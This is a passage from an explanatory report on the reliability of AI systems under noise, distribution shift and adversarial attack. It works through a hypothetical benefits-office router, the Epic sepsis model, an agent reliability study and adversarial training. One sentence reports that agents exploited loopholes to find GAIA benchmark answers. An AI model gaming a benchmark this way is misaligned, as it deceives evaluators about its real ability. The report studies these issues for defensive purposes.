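| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with GPT-5.1 | Charts, diagrams, tables | 26.4% | 0.982 | 0.805 |

On charts, diagrams and tables, the last system has the highest average retention of all 18, yet it gets about three-quarters of the clean questions wrong. It first converts the image to text, which probably loses most of a chart's content even without blur.

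Saxena and colleagues address this by also testing each model without the picture. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% correctly with clean pictures and 42.0% with none. The most damaging distortion lowered its accuracy to 60.0%. The retention ratio of 0.67 understates the damage, because the model lost 63% of the accuracy that the pictures had added.

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 are no longer the newest models, and document readers are still improving. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives a drop of 7.84 points from clean pages to recaptured ones, against 15.04 for the previous version. But a good score on clean pages remains weak evidence. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), most systems were within a few points of each other on clean text in the script used for Hindi. Under blur some hardly changed, while the character error rate of DeepSeek-OCR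 went from 3.58% to 111.8%. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented characters count as errors.)

Simulated noise can also lower performance less than real noise does. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports that the document reader dots.ocr scored 63.8 on clean pages, 56.8 on digitally damaged ones and 38.0 on real recaptured ones, although another reader, GLM-OCR, did better on the recaptured pages than on the simulated damage. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) reports that one system's share of correct answers fell from 82.5% to 24.4% under simulated damage and to 17.6% on real scans. Most tests also leave out combinations of distortions. When Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with two distortions at once, the performance loss in one case was nearly twice the sum of the separate losses.

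### Typing errors

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that imitates human typing errors, using the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged so that the correct answer stays the same. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters at error rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, where 10% means about one typing error for every ten words.

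The models held up fairly well on simple classification. In a task that involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the Qwen models' performance barely changed at the 10% noise rate, and even the OLMo models, trained mostly on English, lost less than ten points at 70%. Accuracy fell more on school mathematics problems, from about 40% to 27% for Qwen at the highest noise rate and from about 48% to 33% for Gemma at the middle one.

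A likely reason is that errors accumulate over several steps. Suppose typing errors reduce the chance of getting any one step right from 98% to 95%. Accuracy on a one-step classification then falls by three percentage points. On a ten-step calculation, if the steps fail independently and nothing corrects them, it falls from 82% (0.98¹⁰) to 60% (0.95¹⁰).

The losses also differed by language. At the 10% rate, Gemma's average score did not fall in English but dropped by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) similarly found that damaged images caused larger relative losses in scripts with little training data. An office that tests its software only in English may not notice if it works worse for applicants who use other languages.

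In two of the three families, larger models lost a smaller share of their scores, though none was immune. Putting more worked examples in the prompt raised scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and mistyped text. Results also depended on how the errors were made. At the 70% rate, one small Gemma model solved 39% of the mathematics problems with realistic typing errors, but only 12% when the program changed letters without regard to the keyboard. A supplier's claim of robustness "to typos" is therefore incomplete unless it states how the typos were produced.

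The closest match to the benefits router is a test in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026). In it, 41 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) sorted 500 voice assistant requests into 60 types. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, but typing errors lowered its accuracy by 11.7 points, from 71.8% to 60.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3 points, falling from 62.4% to 61.1%, which left the two about level. Another model lost 25.9 points. The test used a single random set of errors, so the exact figures may change with a different set, but the difference between losing 11.7 points and losing 1.3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

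They also found that removing punctuation made almost no difference and that converting the text to lower case made none in any of the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean inputs. An effect of exactly zero may just mean that the requests were already in lower case. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), a medical study, gives better evidence. Lower case, brand names and abbreviations changed accuracy by about a point at most, whereas typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points.

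For public services, the most relevant work concerns people who go to court without a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on performance, because lawyers have already tidied the questions. They added typing errors to 100 law-exam questions, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. The experiment is too small to settle much, as they acknowledge. Their stronger argument is that the people whose messages are most likely to confuse a model are also the least able to notice that its answer is wrong.

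All these text models are small or old. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how language models handle scrambled words, cites earlier research in which GPT-4 tolerated misspellings almost as well as humans do. Today's largest models probably do at least as well as GPT-4. But a public office that wants to keep applications on its own computers may well choose a model of the size Ganesh and colleagues tested.

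### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy for noisy inputs is noise augmentation, in which developers add copies of the training pages with artificial blur, specks or typing errors, and keep the correct label on each. The model then learns patterns that remain in the damaged copies.

Training on one kind of noise helps only partly with another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment in which networks trained on one type of blur did not generalize to other types, and training on several types slightly reduced performance. Broader changes to the training images seem to transfer better. Repainting photographs in other artistic styles makes texture a poor guide to the object. When developers added such images to ResNet-50's training data, its mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 69.3%. The office's supplier should therefore train on varied damage and test on kinds it held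 back from training, including real bad scans.

Cleaning the input takes less work, since it may not require a new model. Hendrycks and Dietterich modestly lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error, to 74.5%, by using a filter that evens out local contrast and doing some retraining. Their attempt to remove noise from the images failed. Cleaning can also introduce errors, as when a spelling corrector replaces an unusual surname with a common word.

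A filter cannot restore detail that the scanner did not capture. Vankadaru and DuTell found that models were more likely to rely on the key object in a blurred picture when the original object was put back, but that sharpening the object in a clear picture had no such effect. This suggests that the office should rescan the box for rent arrears rather than sharpen the first scan.

Several readings can be better than one. If the team-assignment software is right on 68% of blurred scans and the office scans each page three times, at least two of the three answers will be right with probability

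$$0.68^3 + 3\times 0.68^2\times 0.32 \approx 0.76.$$

Using three scans recovers two-thirds of the loss, but only if their errors are independent. Scans through the same dirty glass will mostly repeat the same mistake, so someone has to clean the glass between scans.

The last resort is to reject unreadable pages and give them to a clerk. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scanned pages are blurred. On its own, the software reads 640 of the clean pages and 136 of the blurred ones correctly, 776 in all. If clerks read the blurred pages instead and get 95% of them right, the total rises to 830, but they have to read 200 pages by hand.

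It is hard to know which pages to reject. A check for visible blur will miss mild distortions that do a lot of damage. The software's confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Ganesh and colleagues found average gaps between confidence and accuracy ranging from 7 points in one fairly accurate model to 77 in the worst. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models and found that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities behind the answers less dependable. The office should therefore set its confidence threshold using both blurred and clean scans.

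Rejection also burdens some applicants more than others. Those with poor handwriting or an old phone will have their forms sent to clerks more often, and if the clerks take a week to process them, a family without food is no better off than if the software had misread the form.

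## Situations the system was not trained for

The benefits office's router can fail on a cleanly scanned redesigned form because its training pages included nothing like that form, and rescanning won't help. The remedy depends on what has changed, and statisticians classify the possible changes by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is different.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

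The joint distribution *P(x, y)* gives the frequency of every combination of a page *x* and its correct queue *y*. It splits in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

In covariate shift, *P(x)* changes while *P(y | x)* stays the same. For example, the office closes its computer room and more people write by hand, but each application still belongs in the same queue. In label shift, *P(y)* changes while *P(x | y)* stays the same. A factory closes and more families run out of food, but urgent applications look the same as before. In concept shift, *P(y | x)* changes. Parliament lowers the threshold for an urgent case from two months of rent arrears to one, so an application showing one month of arrears now belongs in a different queue.

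A covariate shift of this kind lowers overall accuracy even though the model stays the same. If a router gets 95% of typed forms right and 70% of handwritten ones, its accuracy is 92.5% with nine typed forms for every handwritten one and 82.5% with equal numbers. A tester can predict this drop from the old test pages by weighting each page by *P*_new(*x*) / *P*_old(*x*), which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a typed form and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a handwritten one. The prediction relies heavily on the few handwritten pages, since each now counts five times. The method fails for the redesigned form because *P*_old is zero and there are no old pages to reweight.

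Label shift can raise one measure of a system's performance while lowering another. The router described at the start finds 20 of the 50 urgent applications in every 1,000 and raises 10 false alarms. If the number of urgent applications doubles to 100 in every 1,000, it finds 40, misses 60 and raises about 9 false alarms. Accuracy falls from 96% to 93%, while precision rises from 67% to 81%. A manager who watches only precision will think the router has improved, although it leaves twice as many urgent applications in the ordinary queue.

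After a concept shift, reweighting is useless because the old labels are wrong. Somebody has to label applications again under the new law.

### Equal test scores, different rules

Some models rely on clues that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data, a problem engineers call shortcut learning. Suppose a model routes applications by urgency, and a charity that helps people facing eviction puts a cover sheet with its logo on every application it sends. The model can learn to treat the logo as a sign of urgency. It will still score well in testing, because the test applications come from the same collection and carry the same logo. If the charity later starts helping people with all their forms, the model will send many ordinary applications to the urgent queue.

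Testing may not catch this because of underspecification, which means that many different models usually fit the training data and score equally well on the test. If developers train the router ten times from different random starting values, all ten versions may reach 96%, some by relying on the logo and others on phrases such as "eviction notice". Their scores are similar because the two clues nearly always point to the same answer in the test pages. Which version the office gets is partly a matter of chance, and the versions behave differently only when the clues point to different answers.

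A tester can check beforehand whether the system relies on a shortcut, for instance by removing the logo from urgent applications and seeing whether recall falls. This works well when somebody has already thought of the shortcut.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model used in hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis had several of these problems at once. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells health record software, built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

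*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. The model's was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight stays with alerts involved sepsis. Of the sepsis cases the model caught, just 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

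Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from different definitions of sepsis rather than a change in patients. Epic used billing codes, and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list this among the possible causes of its poor performance in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It looks like a shortcut, since a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

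The mix of patients mattered as well. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 14.7% of cases at two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Nobody has worked out how much of the failure each cause explains, but the model's good score at the developer's hospitals was clearly a poor guide to its performance at other hospitals.

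Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It outperformed the original at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But the score threshold needed to detect 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

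Even the 60% figure is too high, because the test left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Reliability in AI agents

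An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web, querying a database or issuing a refund. It can meet something unfamiliar at every step, whereas the sepsis model only produces a number. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with ordinary variation rather than deliberate attacks. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

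The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where an agent succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They define reliability by twelve metrics in four groups:

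| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same types of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changes in the environment; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination between successes and failures; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations that occur |

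This is broader than the engineering definition of reliability, which is dependable performance over a stated period. Rabanser and colleagues call it a working operationalisation, because nobody has yet settled what counts as an agent failure or what range of conditions an agent should handle.

For outcome consistency, they ran each of *T* tasks five times. If the agent succeeds in a share *p̂*ₜ of its runs at task *t*, then

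$$C_{\text{out}}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t).$$

Consistency here means that an agent either succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt. A task the agent always or never solves scores 1, while one it solves four times in five scores 0.36, and three times in five, 0.04. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines consistency with correctness by measuring how often an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all five only 33% of the time.

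The robustness metrics are retention ratios like those for noisy images, capped at 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}}=\min\!\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},1\Big),\quad R_{\text{env}}=\min\!\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},1\Big),\quad R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\!\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},1\Big).$$

Acc₀ is accuracy under normal conditions. The fault test used a program to disrupt 20% of tool calls with timeouts, server errors and similar faults. The environment test used the program to rename data fields and change date formats. In the prompt test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times, keeping the meaning but imitating how people type in a hurry. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare but catastrophic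 violations.

Averaged over two benchmarks, the accuracy of the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The tracker's pages *Benchmark: GAIA*, *Agent: GPT-5.5*, *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* let readers compare the oldest model with two later ones.

| Model and release | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
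|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 answers nearly five times as many questions correctly as Claude 3 Haiku but is less consistent. Agents were least robust to reworded instructions. Their robustness scores on GAIA were 0.95 or higher for tool faults, with one exception, and at least 0.91 for changes in the environment, but ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 for rewording. The agent with the best overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77 on rewording, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when people phrased the same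 questions differently.

The good fault scores may be partly due to an easy test. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then end in a fault that reached the agent. The environment test was also mild, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, since it did not include new versions of a tool or a reorganised database, which are closer to the benefits office's redesigned form.

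Reliability clearly improved less than accuracy on these scores, but the size of the gap depends on how improvement is measured. An agent that starts at 0.69 can gain at most 0.31. If improvement is measured as the share of the shortfall eliminated, GPT-5.5 had 57% fewer errors than Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA and 32% less unreliability. On τ-bench the reductions were 74% and 63%, a much smaller gap.

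The metrics are also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy, so some of the gain in predictability may just reflect the gain in accuracy. Low accuracy also distorts outcome consistency, because an agent that reliably fails scores well. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency of 0.84 equals the highest of any agent.

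Newer models have not overturned the finding so far. The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The final version also corrected the consistency formula, which had scored every task without a unanimous result as zero, and closed loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers. The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon.

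This evidence comes from two benchmarks, with one software framework for each. It is strong evidence that a rising accuracy score doesn't guarantee reliability, but weaker evidence about how fast reliability is improving. Pan and colleagues note that agent rankings can change with the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper*, a post about the first version, that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

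### How a system can recognise an unfamiliar case

A system that errs on unfamiliar cases does less harm if it can identify them and pass them on. The simplest signal is its own confidence, provided that it is well calibrated. To check calibration, testers sort *N* answers into groups by stated confidence. If group *b* has *n*_b answers, an average confidence *c̄*_b and an actual success rate *ȳ*_b, the expected calibration error is

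$$\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\big|.$$

Besides being well calibrated, the router needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. If it is right on 96% of pages and assigns 96% confidence to every one, its calibration error is zero, but the office still cannot tell which pages to check.

Agents are poor at judging whether they have succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was from 0 to 100. Calibration has improved in recent models, but on GAIA the most accurate agent (79.2%) had an AUROC of 0.57 for telling its successes from its failures, barely better than chance. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers was no better than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. Asking an agent to grade itself is a crude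 method, but an ordinary customer without access to a model's internal probabilities often has little else to go on.

More fundamentally, a system's confidence comes from the same learned patterns as its answer, so both can fail together when the inputs change. If the router relies on the charity's logo, it will be confidently wrong about every ordinary application that carries one. Good calibration on last year's pages is therefore no evidence that its confidence will be reliable on a new kind of page.

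Another approach is to measure how unusual the input is, regardless of the model's answer. Developers can take the model's internal numerical description of a page and calculate its distance from the nearest training pages. They set a threshold that, say, 95% of ordinary pages pass. Suppose that 10 of the day's 1,000 applications are on the new form and the detector catches 9. It also flags about 50 familiar ones, so clerks have to read about 59 applications to find those 9. The detector may also flag a harmless new letterhead, and it can't detect a change in the law, because the pages look the same as before.

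Conformal prediction offers a guarantee instead of a warning. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers and fixes how often the set will contain the right one. Take the software that assigns applications to ten specialist teams. The developers set aside 999 past applications with known teams and calculate for each the score

$$s_i = 1-\hat p(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where *p̂* is the probability the software gave to the correct team. They sort the scores and call the 900th smallest *q*. For a new page *x*, the software returns every team whose score is no higher than *q*:

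$$C(x)=\{\,y : 1-\hat p(y\mid x)\le q\,\}.$$

If the new page comes from the same stream as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 900 at least 90% of the time. Whenever it does, the set contains the correct team. This holds even for poor software, which just produces larger sets. The office can process a page automatically if the set contains exactly one team and give it to a clerk otherwise.

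Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if new forms come from that "same stream", and it applies only on average. Coverage could be 92% for typed forms and 72% for handwritten ones, which averages 90% if one form in ten is handwritten. If half the forms are handwritten, coverage drops to 82%. The office can prevent this by setting a separate *q* for each kind of form. But it has no past scores to rank for the redesigned form, and after a change in the law the 999 labels are out of date.

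### Deferral, fallback and their cost

Deferral means passing a doubtful case to a person. Suppose the office sends all handwritten forms to clerks, who get 95% of them right, and the system is equally accurate on the other forms. Overall accuracy is then 95% whether 10% or 50% of forms are handwritten, so the shift no longer affects it. But at 50%, clerks must read 500 of every 1,000 forms instead of 100. At five minutes a form, that takes about 42 hours instead of 8. The extra work arrives when conditions have changed, and perhaps when the staff are struggling too.

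On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, as Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Some of Waymo's robotaxis put on their hazard lights and stopped short of junctions, while others stopped in the middle of them and forced drivers to swerve around the cars.

Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for a "confirmation check" first, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the blackout, but this self-reported figure doesn't give a success rate without a count of the failures. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company blamed the trouble on the number of requests, which overwhelmed its ability to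 answer.

Deferring to a human works for one car at one broken traffic light but can fail when hundreds of cars need help at once. If 300 cars request help together and 20 people take a minute over each answer, the last car waits 15 minutes in the road. (These numbers are invented because the news reports do not give Waymo's staffing.) Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that stopped cars could block roads in an earthquake or a fire. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and later updated the cars' software to account for regional power cuts.

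So a system also needs a fallback for when nobody answers. Stopping is sensible for a single car with a faulty sensor if it can reach the kerb, but hundreds of cars stopping at junctions would create a new danger. At the benefits office, if the software leaves applications it cannot read in the ordinary queue, a backlog will hide urgent cases. Moving them all to the urgent queue is safer when there are only a few, but it would overwhelm the urgent team if every form had changed. It might be better to have any available clerk quickly check them for signs that someone has no food or is about to lose their home.

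Too many handovers also wear people out. In the test of the second sepsis model, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing the repeats.

How much of this drawback is worth accepting depends on how the answers are used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable if its output takes effect without review.

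### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a shift that builds up while a system is in use, and different kinds require different checks. The office can detect covariate shift by looking for changes in the inputs, such as a rising share of handwritten pages or of pages that the detector flags. A change in the share of applications that the router sends to the urgent team may indicate label shift, although a new fault in the router would look the same. Neither check reveals concept shift, so clerks also have to label a sample of recent applications under the current rules and compare their answers with the router's.

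Such samples have to be fairly large. If true accuracy is 95% and clerks check 100 random pages a week, the measured figure will often vary by four points either way by chance, so a real fall to 90% could pass unnoticed for weeks. Checking 400 pages halves the margin to about two points but takes 33 hours at five minutes a page. Someone must also have the authority to switch the router off or send it for repair based on the results, as the OECD's clause on override envisages.

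Recall takes the most work to monitor. In the original example, 30 of the 970 applications in the ordinary queue are urgent ones that were missed, so clerks would have to read about 320 applications to find ten of them. The office could instead wait for applicants to complain, which takes no work, but by then some of them will have gone without food.

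## Attempts to deceive the system

When a benefits office uses an AI system to sort applications into queues, dust, typing errors and redesigned forms occur regardless of which mistakes the system tends to make, whereas a claims broker trying to deceive it looks for those mistakes. If the office promptly tells applicants which queue they are in, the broker can use that information to check each guess.

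Average performance is therefore a poor guide here. The figure that matters is the worst-case loss, and a developer who expects an opponent looks for the model that makes it smallest. If θ stands for the model's internal numbers and Δ for the set of changes the opponent can make, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

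*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) treats attack and defence as the two halves of this formula. The part inside the brackets represents an opponent who knows the model and picks the most damaging change δ for each page. The part outside represents the developer, who chooses the model knowing that the opponent will do this. If the final value is close to zero, hardly any change in Δ can cause an error, but this result does not cover changes outside Δ. An opponent who corrupts the training data acts earlier and calls for different countermeasures.

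### How small changes add up

Simple arithmetic shows why changes too small to notice can alter an answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a linear model. Suppose the router multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and treats a positive score as urgent. The weights average 0.1 in absolute size. The opponent shifts every input by 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), always in the direction that lowers the score. The score then moves by

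$$1{,}000\times 0.1\times 0.01 = 1.0.$$

An urgent page's score drops from 0.6 to −0.4, so the page goes to the ordinary queue. Each shift is only about 2.5 of the 255 grey steps a scanner typically records.

Random shifts of the same size change the score far less because their effects mostly cancel out. With 1,000 inputs and weights that all have an absolute size of exactly 0.1, random shifts typically move the score by about 0.03 (0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000), a thirtieth as much as deliberate ones. The gap widens as inputs are added, since the deliberate effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the random effect only with its square root. Even a year of testing random shifts would almost certainly miss the harmful combination.

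Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen. Using the calculations that developers use in training, they altered images of handwritten digits so that a network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were large, up to a quarter of the range from black to white, though people could still read the digits. An office that sends only low-confidence pages to a clerk would have missed most of these errors. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Augmentation that prepares a router for a dusty scanner would therefore do little to protect it from the broker's deliberate changes.

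The linear explanation is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The arithmetic still explains why many small changes can add up to a large effect, but the vulnerability of deep networks has other causes too.

Keeping the model secret helps only somewhat. An attacker can prepare altered inputs on a substitute, because an input that fools one network often fools another. When Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their hardened networks directly, it classified 50.0% of the altered photographs correctly. When they prepared the same kind of attack on a separately trained copy, the original network classified 64.2% correctly.

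### Adversarial training and its cost

In adversarial training, a program searches for a damaging change to every page in each batch of training pages. The developers then adjust the model on the altered pages, with their correct labels, and repeat the search because the adjusted model has different weaknesses. These searches make adversarial training take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to estimates cited in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

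Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range. With ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.8% of those altered by their strongest attack. Small networks did much worse, and some gave every picture the same label.

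Researchers now compare hardened models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of four attacks known as AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 of the leaderboard's models in *VanillaBench*. The table compares RobustBench's two leaders with the 2017 result, the model of Wang and colleagues, and one from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). All the figures under attack except the first come from AutoAttack. ImageNet's photographs are larger and belong to 1,000 classes.

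| Model | Photographs | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| RobustBench leader, July 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| RobustBench leader, July 2026 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

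Progress has been steady but slow for such a narrow task. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the best work, and Wang and colleagues already report an ImageNet result well above its leader. Their network has a billion parameters and was trained on a collection of more than a billion images. It still misclassifies 29 of every 100 photographs when each pixel is changed by at most 1.6% of its range.

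The loss of accuracy on ordinary images is easy to miss because papers on hardened models seldom include an ordinary model's score for comparison. Bunzel found that hardened models trailed ordinary ones of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of all matches used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but every ImageNet match was exact. The best hardened ImageNet model on the leaderboard was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary model of any design.

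The linear router illustrates one possible reason for this loss of accuracy. The opponent's best shift moves the score by 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights, so every clue the router uses gives the opponent another way to change the score. Training against the opponent therefore tends to make the router drop weak clues, each of which helped a little on honest pages. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy, though, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it slightly reduced errors on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

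Whether a hardened router is worth using depends on how often applications are manipulated. Suppose an ordinary router correctly handles 96% of honest applications and none of the manipulated ones, while a hardened router correctly handles 88% and 60%. If a share *q* of applications is manipulated, the hardened router is better overall only when 0.60*q* is greater than 0.08(1 − *q*), or *q* is above about 12%. Below that share, it adds more errors on honest applications than it prevents on manipulated ones, so an office with one dishonest broker would do better to keep the ordinary router and look for the broker.

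Adversarial training also protects mainly against the changes that developers included in Δ. Wang and colleagues trained their network against small changes to every pixel, then tested it against attacks that limit the total change and so can concentrate it on fewer pixels. Accuracy was 46.7% on these attacks, compared with 71.0% on the kind used in training. The broker's phrases differ even more from the training attacks, because pasting in a sentence is not a small change to a picture. To train against such phrases, developers would need a different Δ, made up of changes in wording that leave the facts of a claim the same.

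### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

A search for damaging changes can always miss the worst one. Randomised smoothing avoids the search and gives a mathematical guarantee for each page. The office takes the scan *x*, makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy and runs the router *f* on all of them. The answer that wins the most votes becomes the answer of the "smoothed" router *g*:

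$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

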